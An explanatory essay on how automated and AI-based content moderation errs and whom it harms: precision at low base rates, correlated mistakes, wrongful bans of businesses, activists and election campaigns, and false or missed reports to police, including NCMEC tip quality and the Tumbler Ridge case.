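In most tests of models, violations make up a far larger share of the content than they do on a platform. In Zefr's test, 55% of the videos were risky. On Twitter in September 2022, 0.29% of posts were hateful, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*.

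Take a model that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted posts. The table shows what happens when it scans a million posts, and when it judges a review queue in which half the posts are violations:

| | All posts | Review queue |
|---|---|---|
| Posts judged | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Violations among them | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong flags | 9,990 | 10 |
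| Precision | 9% | 99% |

The model and its error rates are the same in both columns. To reach 90% precision on all posts while catching 950 violations, the model could wrongly flag only about 106 permitted posts, or one in every 9,400. A real review queue would be harder to judge than the table suggests, because the permitted posts in it were sent there for looking like violations.

The Twitter study found much the same pattern with real posts. The best older classifier in each language ranked about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% by score. In a million tweets, the top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, of which roughly 1,450 would be hateful. A platform that automatically removed all 32,000 would be wrong about 95% of the time. GPT-5.1 also had very low precision when it caught a large share of the hateful tweets.

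The rarity of violating posts affects human reviewers too, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. If 1,000 of a million posts broke the rules, a reviewer who wrongly flagged 1% of the permitted posts would also make 9,990 wrong flags, and would take years to review them all. Reviewers avoid this problem because they mostly see posts that have already been flagged, so a fair comparison between models and people has to use posts from the same stage of the process. If a model makes fewer mistakes than reviewers on flagged posts, that doesn't justify letting it scan every post on its own.

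### Speed and shared mistakes

Speed is an advantage because a hateful video removed within a minute can't do much harm. TikTok said in the same report that it removed 94.8% of the flagged videos within 24 hours of posting. But a permitted video can be removed just as quickly, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026) includes one employee's warning that faster systems can make mistakes at a greater scale.

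A model that makes fewer mistakes per decision than human reviewers can still increase the total number of mistakes on a platform. Suppose a company uses a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision and, because each decision is so cheap, has it judge five times as many posts. If the posts are equally difficult, the model will make 4.35 times as many mistakes as the reviewers did. It will also catch many more violations, so the change may still be worthwhile.

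A model's mistakes may also be *correlated*, meaning that they occur together because they have a common cause. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each judge 1,000 posts a day, and one of them misunderstands a new rule about quoting slurs and wrongly removes 20 replies that day. If a single model judges all the posts instead and misapplies the rule in the same way, it wrongly removes 20,000.

Meta has reported one such incident. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled false positives for what the company called a "very brief period". Meta didn't disclose how long the problem lasted or how many posts it affected. It also didn't say which system was at fault, and any software that makes millions of decisions could fail like this, so there is no reason to assume that a language model was involved.

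Quarterly averages make such incidents look small. If mistakes doubled for three days in a 92-day quarter, the quarterly total would rise by only about 3%, even though people who posted on those days would face twice the usual risk of a wrongful removal.

Human mistakes are correlated too, because reviewers follow the same rules and take the same courses. In the Instagram figures, for example, better training changed the labels enough to move the measured prevalence by half. A shared fault is also easier to repair in software. An engineer can correct it once and restore all the affected posts, while a company with thousands of confused reviewers has to retrain them and can't easily tell which of their old decisions were wrong. But somebody has to notice the software fault first, and Meta has been cutting the staff most likely to do so.

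### What human moderation was like

Few platforms had many careful moderators who knew the community and had time to think, though critics of automation sometimes compare models with such people. On Twitter, whose moderation in 2022 combined software and people, 80% of the hateful tweets in one study were still up five months later. Twitter was no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate. The clarity of the violation also made little difference, as Twitter had removed 20.4% of the tweets that all three annotators considered hateful and 21.3% of those that only one did.

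The researchers attribute this record to a lack of resources rather than the limits of detection, so it supports hiring more reviewers as much as replacing them. Still, a model would not need to be very accurate to improve on it.

Individual moderators are inconsistent as well. On Reddit, moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had been in the job an average of 51 days longer than that colleague, which suggests that some of the disputes came from inexperience. People also bring their prejudices to the work. Sap's team found that annotators who held more racist beliefs rated Black users' dialect as more toxic. Such a bias is easier to find in a model because it can be tested with matched sentences, whereas a human reviewer would soon notice the test.

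The work can also do lasting damage to moderators, who spend their days looking at violence and abuse and have often been poorly paid contractors. Harrison Dupré recalls that Sama, Meta's longtime moderation partner in Africa, has been called a "sweatshop" for its treatment of moderators. APC, which strongly opposes Meta's cuts, accepts that moderation has long depended on underpaid workers and "outsourced trauma". The journalist Charles Arthur, whom Heer quotes, notes that the public disapproves when companies traumatise moderators, and then complains about lost jobs and accountability when software replaces them.

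The case for sparing moderators from reviewing posts is strongest for graphic material, and Meta has named repetitive reviews of such content as work better suited to AI. A video of a beheading is much worse to view than an argument about a reclaimed slur, and judging it usually requires less knowledge of the speaker. There are exceptions, such as footage that documents a war crime. But in general, the posts that harm moderators most are not the ones that models most often misclassify, so a platform could automate much of the graphic material and keep people for the posts that models often get wrong.

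Automation won't end reviewers' exposure to disturbing posts, because people still have to label examples, check samples and hear appeals. If software handles the easy posts, the remaining reviewers may see a higher proportion of disturbing ones. Reviewers who lose their jobs no longer have to see this material, but they also lose their income, and many might have preferred to keep working with shorter shifts, better pay and a counsellor.

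## What wrongful removals and bans do to people

The harm from a wrongful removal or ban depends on what the platform took away, how long the person went without it, and what the platform accused them of. Accuracy figures don't reflect these differences, because a deleted joke and a deleted business account each count as one mistake. Most documented cases come from journalists, and outsiders can seldom tell what kind of software made the decision. The cases are therefore good evidence of how wrongful removals affect people, but weak evidence of how often language models are responsible.

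### A lost post

In December 2024, a TikTok user named Miller posted a video describing what was in a package of abortion pills from the nonprofit carafem and what taking the pills at home involves. The video had been up for at least a week when TikTok removed it for violating its community standards, Fortune (2025) reported. Miller tried to appeal, but the app didn't give her that option. She emailed the company for months asking what was wrong with the video, and suspects that no person ever wrote back. Whether a language model judged the video is unknown.

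Miller lost an audience, and people looking for the information had one fewer source. For most posts the loss is small, and the author can write a replacement. But some posts, like directions to a protest, are useful for only a few hours, so restoring them the next day doesn't help.

One decision can also remove far more than one post. In 2024, the Kansas Reflector, a small news site, tried to share a column that criticised Facebook, and Facebook rejected the link. Within about half an hour, the block covered all of the site's posts from the previous four years, about 6,000 stories, according to Kansas Reflector's *‘Facebook has nuked our page’*. This happened well before Meta began using language models for much of its review queue.

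### Lost income and records

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion under its rules on fraud and deception. Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected her appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Her husband compared it to someone shutting your storefront overnight. The *New York Times* reported the case, and *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) retells it.

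A ban does more damage than a removal because it takes away everything the account holds. The Hansons' followers were their customers, and the Hansons couldn't take them to another site. Other people keep their only copies of files on a platform. In *Meta AI Wrongly Accuses Teacher Of Child Exploitation*, Fabbri describes a Canadian high school teacher who lost 15 years of photographs, along with access she needed for work. Meta restored her account only after the broadcaster CBC Toronto asked about it.

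These reports are solid evidence that some people have lost their living or their records through wrongful bans, but they can't show how many. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, but some may have signed in sympathy, and others may have broken the rules. The press cases aren't a fair sample either, because reporters prefer people whose innocence is easy to establish, and Meta has a reason to re-examine a ban once a reporter calls. Other cases go unrecorded, such as when someone loses a small shop's page and tells only their family.

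Meta says that its older tools banned all five accounts the *Times* asked about, and that its new ones make fewer mistakes. Outsiders have only Meta's word for this, though the first claim is plausible for Hanson, whose ban came in the same month that Meta announced the new systems. If the older tools did ban all five, the cases are evidence against automated enforcement in general and not against language models.

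People who get an account back can lose it again. Constantin mentions an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright, and then restored once more.

### False accusations

Athenia Rodney has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, though she says everything she posts is suitable for families. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the *Times* intervened.

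Hackers had taken over Rodney's accounts. If the hackers used them to post illegal material, the software may have judged the material correctly but wrongly treated Rodney as the person who posted it. Error rates for posts don't capture this kind of mistake, because a ban is a judgement about a person as well as a post.

In WRTV's *Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation*, a woman in Indianapolis describes the same accusation. Meta replied that it acts on accounts that violate its policies and that people can appeal. Meta acted on 4.6 million pieces of content for child sexual exploitation in the first quarter of 2025 and 9.9 million in the fourth.

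That growth may mean that Meta caught more real abuse. The error rate isn't public, but if even one in 1,000 of the 9.9 million actions was a mistake, Meta made 9,900 such mistakes in three months.

Damage to a reputation is harder to document than the loss of an account. A platform normally sends its accusation to the account's owner, so customers and colleagues may see only that the page has gone. The reports show that Meta made these accusations, but contain less evidence that other people believed them. Being called a child abuser is still distressing in private, and it is much more dangerous if the platform also reports the person to the police.

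People who seek help from the press may have to make the accusation against them public. To get her accounts back, Rodney had to let a newspaper publish what Meta had accused her of.

A company has good reason to act on weak evidence of child abuse, because missing a real case is much worse than hiding a harmless photograph. It has less reason to accuse someone on the same evidence. It could hide the photograph at a low threshold but require much stronger evidence before deleting the account and naming the offence.

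### Self-censorship

People who fear a ban may stop posting things that the rules allow. Suppose a creator earns $2,000 a month from an account where she posts mostly about cooking but sometimes about sexual health, and each sexual health post has a 0.5% chance of causing a wrongful ban that takes three months to reverse. A ban would cost her $6,000, so her expected loss is $30 for each sexual health post. If each of these posts earns her $20, she has a financial reason to stop making them.

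Others still post about the subject but change their wording. On TikTok, people write "unalive" for "kill" and "seggs" for "sex", a practice known as *algospeak*. For *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* (2023), Ella Steen and colleagues interviewed 19 TikTok creators who did this. Some wrote "le$bean" for "lesbian". The creators tried to predict how the software would analyse a video and to choose spellings that it would miss but their audience would still find. They thought the moderation ignored context and was biased against marginalised communities.

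Nineteen interviews can show why people change their spelling but not how common this is. Changed spelling is also evidence of what users believe about the software. A rumour that TikTok suppresses a word can make thousands of people avoid it, even if the rumour is false. Companies that explain removals badly encourage such rumours, because users who don't know which word caused a removal will avoid every word that might have.

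The evidence about what people do after a removal is better. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) studied 412 million Facebook comments. The researchers compared comments that scored just above the threshold for automatic action with comments that scored just below it. These should be nearly identical apart from what Facebook did to them, so the comparison works much like an experiment. After Facebook deleted a comment, its author broke the rules less often and also commented less, but the drop in commenting ended sooner. The researchers concluded that deletion had deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting.

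The study is somewhat reassuring because it rules out a large, lasting drop in commenting among people near the threshold, but it can't show whether they stopped discussing a particular subject. It measured rule-breaking by the number of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. Suppose Facebook wrongly deletes a woman's comment about racism, and she then comments only about football. If she comments as much as before and has fewer comments deleted, she looks the same in the data as someone who has learned to follow the rules.

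Language models could make this better or worse for creators. A model that recognises "seggs" as "sex" makes the disguise useless, but if it can also identify that the video is about contraception, the creator no longer needs one. People will probably keep using disguised words until they trust the model to distinguish sex education from sexual content.

### Lula's accounts in Brazil

A wrongful removal can also limit a group's ability to take part in public debate, and the timing of a removal matters most during an election. In autumn 2026, Meta restricted accounts belonging to a president, a protest movement and a Senate candidate within about five weeks.

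President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil was running for re-election against Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and son of a former president. On 23 September, Meta briefly stopped Lula's campaign page from running political advertisements. It told the campaign that "some of its activities don't follow our rules" without specifying which activities or rules, according to Martins (2026), in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions*. The same day, Meta took down Revelando Brasil, an Instagram profile that had just published a viral video about Bolsonaro's alleged links to political scandals. Meta later reversed both decisions.

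More complaints followed in October, when Lula's party said that some of his posts had no share button or reached fewer people, and that some of his stories blocked reactions, lost their sound or played too fast, according to Reuters' *Meta employees said Lula's accounts were hindered during Brazil election, Folha reports* (2026). The newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* had seen internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that restrictions had hurt Lula's accounts. His campaign also complained after automatic translation turned "Flávio, future prisoner!!" into "Flávio future president!!", as Wallace recounts.

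Meta admitted that "technical issues" had reduced the reach of Lula's content, according to Ribeiro (2026), in *Meta admits "technical issues" hurt Lula online. His campaign sees bias*. It denied any political bias. Savarese (2026) reports in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* that Meta attributed the problem to a combination of global glitches, strict anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations. One glitch froze view counts on Instagram's short videos in more than 100 countries, and another disrupted one way of creating advertisements for a day.

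Meta said that people could still see the videos as usual, so the frozen counts would have made posts look less popular than they were, but they don't explain a real loss of reach. A global fault also can't easily explain why one candidate suffered more than another, unless that candidate relied more on the broken feature. Brazil's electoral prosecutors similarly argued that the errors varied by candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign also said that Meta had treated it unfairly.

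Meta's explanations don't attribute the restrictions to a language model's judgment of a post. After the electoral court ordered equal treatment, Meta promised that a person would check any automatic restriction on the two campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*). This promise suggests that software had imposed at least some of the restrictions.

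Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8% of the valid votes despite the restrictions, but nobody can say how many votes he lost because of them.

### No Kings and the Senate candidate in Florida

On 17 October, No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, held thousands of events across the United States to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the movement's Instagram account. Legum (2026) reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that the organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m., when much of the day they had planned for was over.

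Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the suspension an error. On the day of the suspension, he suggested that the account had been posting, sharing or commenting unusually often. The next day, he said the cause was the account's reading activity. Meta's network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the earlier volume. Stone said the automated protections "incorrectly" took the account offline because this activity resembled a bot's. *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes his explanation at length.

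The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) ran under a line saying that Claude had triggered the suspension. By Meta's account, a language model was doing the reading, and a security system judged how fast it read. Neither was judging the protest movement's posts, so no post was misread. The case shows what a badly timed ban can do, but it is not evidence of how well language models apply rules on hate or threats.

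Ten days later, Meta suspended an Instagram account that Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was using the account, Latinos Con Angie, to post live from her rally in a county with a large Puerto Rican community. Instagram's notice cited the rules on "account integrity" but gave no details, according to *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* (McMorris, 2026). The account came back about an hour later.

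Carbonaro (2026) reports in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* that the notice gave Nixon until 25 April 2027 to appeal. Six months may be ample for someone who has lost personal photographs, but the election was seven days away.

Meta had offered no public explanation by 29 October. On election day, Wallace listed the case among those that Meta had blamed on errors in its systems. It is not known whether a language model was involved.

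### Bias or bad luck

Many people saw a pattern in these cases. *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate’s Instagram Page?* (Ferguson, 2026) mentions them alongside Meta's donations of $5 million to Trump's White House ballroom and $1 million to his inauguration. The campaign group Common Cause called the No Kings suspension "an alarming act of corporate censorship".

Ordinary mistakes could produce the same headlines. Suppose 5,000 accounts belong to American candidates, parties and campaign groups, and each has a 0.1% chance of being mistakenly suspended in a given week. About five would be suspended every week, and each owner would have reason to suspect a political motive. Republicans have had such trouble too. About two weeks before the 2024 election, Facebook admitted that it had wrongly removed an ad by Mike Rogers, who was running for the Senate in Michigan. His campaign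 said this had happened three times in one weekend, according to The Daily Wire's *Facebook Says It Mistakenly Blocked GOP Senate Candidate’s Ad*.

When Facebook blocked the critical column in Kansas, Techdirt (2024) argued that a benign explanation was much more likely than deliberate censorship, and that assuming the worst makes it harder to hold Meta accountable for its real failings. This advice is sensible and probably fits most of the 2026 cases. But a few examples from each party don't show that Meta makes mistakes about both equally often. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many accounts were wrongly suspended for each party and how many were at risk.

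Mistaken bans also do harm by creating suspicion. If a company can't promptly explain why it silenced a candidate, her supporters may reasonably doubt that the contest was fair, even if the cause was a faulty filter. Michael McConnell, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, described such bans as "not only inexplicable: unexplained", according to a summary of Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

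### Whether some groups lose more

Audits show that detection systems often make more mistakes on posts connected with targeted groups, but they don't measure what people lost, so researchers have mostly had to ask users. Oliver Haimson and colleagues surveyed social media users in the United States for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021). Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported losing posts and accounts more often than others.

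Conservatives, transgender people and Black people had lost different kinds of posts. Conservatives' removed posts were often offensive or misinformation, so many of those removals followed the platforms' rules. Transgender people had often lost posts about being transgender or queer, and Black people had lost posts about racism. Many of these posts were within the rules or in a grey area. A platform that compared only the number of removals would have missed that transgender and Black people had much more reason to call their removals mistakes.

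Participants described their own removals, and people tend to think their own posts were fine. The survey supports the claim that some groups lose more permitted posts, but it predates moderation by large language models, so it can't show whether the newer systems have made this better or worse. Wisniak expects them to make it worse, but comparable data on people's losses under the new systems is lacking.

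Recent counts of bans are hard to interpret. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly average was about six times higher in 2026. Meta may have banned more accounts, or more people may have heard of the group and reported their bans to it. The counts may also include justified takedowns.

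Unequal removals don't automatically have a large effect on public debate. Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss policing in a city, and 1,000 of them belong to a minority. The platform wrongly suspends 6% of the minority's accounts and 2% of the rest:

| | Minority accounts | Other accounts | Minority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the suspensions | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10.0% |
| After the suspensions | 940 | 8,820 | 9.6% |
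| If a quarter of the remaining minority accounts also fall silent | 705 | 8,820 | 7.4% |

Though the minority's suspension rate is three times as high, its share of the discussion hardly changes. That share falls much further if people who kept their accounts become afraid to use them. Losing one large account could matter more than either the other suspensions or this fear, because a group may depend on a few organisers to reach everyone else. So the size of this harm depends mostly on self-censorship and on who gets banned, the two factors researchers know least about.

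### The objection that a platform may host what it likes

Some people would reply that none of this wrongs anybody. A newspaper doesn't have to print every letter, and a pub can ask a customer to leave. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A social media platform is private property, and its owner may choose what to host.
2. Nobody has a right to use someone else's property to reach an audience.
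3. So a platform that removes a post takes away nothing that its author had a right to, and wrongs nobody.

The objection has legal support in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a company that selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed is exercising its own freedom of speech. This freedom also protects things that most people value. For example, a forum for cancer patients should be able to remove arguments about football.

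But even if both premises are true, they cover only some of the harms. Rodney complains that Meta falsely accused her of a terrible crime, which would wrong her no matter who owned the servers. The teacher's photographs belonged to her, and a right to close her account wouldn't include a right to destroy them, just as a landlord's right to end a lease doesn't include a right to destroy the tenant's furniture.

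For posts and audiences, one reply is that people depend on the platform, as the Hansons did when they built a business on Meta's sites. Dependence alone isn't enough, since a café that depends on one loyal customer has no right to keep him. The reply has force because Meta encourages businesses to depend on it, earns money when they do, and controls the only route to their followers. An objector could fairly say that the Hansons should have kept a mailing list, but a candidate for office has to reach voters where they already are. At most, this reply supports a duty to give people warning, reasons and time to recover their records, not a duty to host them forever.

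A reply based on *discrimination* accepts that nobody is owed a place on the platform. Nobody is owed a meal at a restaurant either, but a restaurant open to the public can't turn away Black customers. A company that knows its model removes three times as many permitted posts by Black users, and keeps using it when a fairer one is available, is doing something similar, even if no employee intends it. This reply doesn't apply to the Hansons, because nothing suggests that Meta banned them for belonging to a group. It may not apply to No Kings either, since many people think a private publisher may favour a political side.

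For false positives, the best reply is that the platform promised to follow its rules. Meta publishes its standards, asks users to obey them and cites them when it removes something. If it removes a post that those standards allow, it breaks that promise. The objector can answer that terms of service usually let a company remove whatever it wants, so the promise may be hard to enforce in court. But users rely on the published rules when they decide what to post, and the company wants them to. This reply also leaves the owner free to choose the rules. A forum can ban football and delete every post about it, but it shouldn't delete a recipe and cite that rule as the reason.

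Meta seems to accept this standard. It called the No Kings suspension incorrect and apologised, rather than defending it as an owner's choice about what to host.

A broken promise isn't always a serious wrong, and a company that judges billions of posts will make mistakes however careful it is. The complaint is stronger when the company could easily have avoided the mistake, or when it leaves the person no way to correct it in time. Nixon got her account back within about an hour, but when Hanson appealed, Meta told her she couldn't ask again.

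## Reports to police and emergency services

Meta could give Nixon her account back within an hour, but a report to the police is much harder to undo, because people outside the company then decide whether to question someone, search their messages or visit their home. Companies send such reports mostly about child abuse, threats of violence and risk of suicide. A wrong flag can get an innocent person investigated, and someone may die if the company misses or ignores a warning.

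### From flag to investigation

The reporting chain from companies to police is best documented for child abuse. US law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material, enticement of children and child sex trafficking once they become aware of it. The reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes them to the police. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, nearly all from companies.

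| Step | Who acts | How a mistake can end there |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The company's software | The score falls below the threshold |
| Company check | An employee or contractor, if anyone | The person sees that the image or message is harmless |
| Report | NCMEC | Staff give the report low priority |
| Investigation | Police and judges | An officer closes the case, or a judge refuses a warrant |

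Companies usually report threats and suicide risk directly to the police or emergency services, which leaves one fewer chance to catch a mistake.

Matching uploads to the digital fingerprints of known abuse images takes little judgement, because NCMEC's analysts have already reviewed each image at least three times before adding it to the list. Software that looks for new images, or for adults grooming children in chats, has to interpret the content itself, so mistakes are more likely.

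A mistake does the least harm if the company catches it in its own check, before anyone outside has heard the accusation. The check can also matter in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed.

Meta sent NCMEC over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, or about 28,000 a day. More than 2 million concerned shared photos and videos of abuse, and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult asking a child for sexual images. If a person spent two minutes on each report, Meta would need roughly 120 people working eight-hour shifts every day. The work would be distressing, but 120 is a small number for a company that has employed thousands of reviewers. However, Meta's promise to keep people involved in reports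 to law enforcement doesn't mean that somebody checks every one.

NCMEC can't make up for companies not checking files before they report them. Its analysts labelled 14.6 million files in 2025, while companies sent in 61.8 million, many of them duplicates.

### The father and the medical photographs

A case that Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in August 2022 shows how most of these checks can fail to protect an innocent person. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, so he took some with his phone, which automatically copied them to Google's servers. Google's software flagged them, and two days later he lost his account, along with his email, contacts, family photographs and phone number.

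Google reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for the contents of his account. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore the account.

The software correctly detected a naked child in the picture, but it had no information about why Mark had taken it, just as the text of the Red Lion post doesn't show who wrote it. Google's human reviewers didn't know the reason either. The company told Hill that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the pictures, so they confirmed the flag when they should have corrected it. Only the police looked at the rest of the evidence, and by then they had searched through his private life.

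The case predates the use of large language models for this work. A current model could read the messages to the doctor along with the photographs and might clear a father in the same situation, but it would have to search more of his correspondence than the old software did.

### What investigators said about the tips

In 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, asked NCMEC about eight companies that had sent 81% of the previous year's reports. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) summarises NCMEC's answers, which were mostly complaints.

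The worst reports came from Amazon, which scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and reported 1,098,047 of them. People reviewed them only afterwards and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. Amazon retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. The reports named no suspects or locations, so the false ones put few people in danger of arrest, but police couldn't act on the real ones either. The false reports also distorted public statistics, because Amazon's scan produced nearly three-quarters of the 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI that NCMEC had counted in 2025.

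TikTok routinely reported material unrelated to child exploitation, some of which showed adults or clothed children, according to The Washington Times (2026). Discord reported adult and gory content. When police gave feedback on Snapchat's reports, they called more than 80% of them impossible to act on. Investigators closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's because they had too little information to open a case.

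Police may be unable to use a report even when the software's detection was correct. If the software correctly flags a man for soliciting a child but the company leaves his location out of the report, the child is still unprotected. So the 28% and 36% aren't error rates for Meta's detection, though they do show how much correct detection can go unused.

Meta's age classifier is more relevant to language models, because it estimates a person's age from what they write and do. Suppose two adults exchange sexual messages, and one of them likes cartoons and has many teenage contacts. If the classifier labels this person as probably 15, the other adult becomes a suspected child abuser. NCMEC complained of false positives from this tool. In its reply to Grassley, Meta (2026) conceded that its reports hadn't adequately explained why it thought a self-declared adult was a minor. Police therefore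 couldn't get a judge's permission to request records, which protected abusers as well as innocent adults who had been messaging someone the classifier mistook for a minor.

Meta now includes at least 30 messages of conversation in text-based reports, so that an officer can see whether anyone mentioned their age. Since December 2025, it has also marked reports in which only the classifier suggests that the user is a minor. This is a sensible fix, because police can then see when the user's age is a guess.

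Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that a coding error at NCMEC was causing some of the overload by sending low-priority reports straight to the police units that investigate crimes against children. Fixing the error cut the number of reports reaching those units by about 45%, not counting reports about abuse images.

By August, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people confirm what its web scans find before it reports anything. NCMEC and the companies seldom specify what kind of software raised a flag, so these complaints are evidence about automated reporting in general, and the share due to language models is unknown.

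### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five children and a teacher before killing herself, DW (2026) reported.

OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. She had described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The conversations were private, but OpenAI had to decide whether to alert police, as a platform does when a user posts a threat.

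OpenAI's fullest explanation is a letter from its vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account, but OpenAI did not contact the police because, O'Leary wrote, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

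About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026), which again relies on the *Journal*'s reporting. In a lawsuit filed in September, the province of British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested that claim. A recommendation that managers overruled would be much more damaging to OpenAI than a debate among staff.

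In June 2025, the software's warning about Van Rootselaar reached people at OpenAI, who decided that it fell short of the threshold for a report to police. A more accurate model would have changed nothing at that point. Detection failed later, when Van Rootselaar opened a second account and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return didn't find it. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public.

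OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. Staff can now refer a user to the police even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if staff found it today. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and a better search for returning users. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

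O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, which she sent 16 days after the attack. So OpenAI had probably begun to loosen the criteria while Van Rootselaar was still alive, and didn't apply the looser version to accounts it had already banned. Solomon later asked for such a retrospective review, covering a year of flagged messages, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

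The staff in June didn't know what would happen, and they presumably saw many other users describe violence without ever committing any, as novelists and frightened teenagers do. The old threshold was therefore not obviously wrong. Whether her conversations stood out depends on what she wrote, which the public hasn't seen. OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the conversations. By the end of October it was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

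### Judging the risk of suicide

Companies disagree about whether to call the police when someone seems suicidal. Meta alerts first responders when it thinks there is an imminent risk of harm, so that they can check on the person. In 2025, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

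Judging this risk from text is hard. *Beyond Final-Token Classification*, a September 2026 paper about a system that rates Reddit posts, warns that posts may contain quotation, sarcasm or fiction, or be about somebody else. For example, a woman who writes "I can't do this any more" may be quoting her late brother's last message. The system also copies exact phrases from the post as evidence for its rating, but the paper cautions that the quoted phrase may not be what produced the rating. An emergency dispatcher who sees an alarming phrase next to a high score could easily assume that the phrase produced the score.

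A published false positive rate may not show how often a system would send the police to someone who doesn't need them. *Protective Factor-Aware Dynamic Influence Learning for Suicide Risk Prediction on Social Media* (2025) compared its own system with language models including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on posts by 500 Reddit users. It counted a false positive whenever a system placed someone above the correct level on a scale of risk. Two systems that each rate 12 people in 100 too high would have the same false positive rate on this measure, even if one moved all 12 from the lowest level to the next and the other moved them all to the top. The first error might show people a helpline number they didn't need, while the second might lead to a police visit. A platform that plans to call the police needs the error rate at the risk level that would trigger a call.

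Even a model that agreed perfectly with the people who labelled such posts would miss anyone who wrote cheerfully in their last week.

Some evidence suggests that models judge risk least reliably when it is neither very high nor very low. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate the risk in 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with the lowest. For the questions in between, how often the chatbots answered directly didn't reliably follow the clinicians' ratings. The study tested which questions chatbots would answer, which is only indirect evidence of how they judge risk, and the models are now old. But a threshold for calling the police would have to fall in this middle range, since the extreme cases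 are easy.

Missed warnings are also well documented. NCMEC found that Meta had failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts in its reports. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to focus on the most urgent cases. Both accounts can be true, since sending fewer warnings risks leaving out some that matter. Meta has since changed its training and procedures for these reports.

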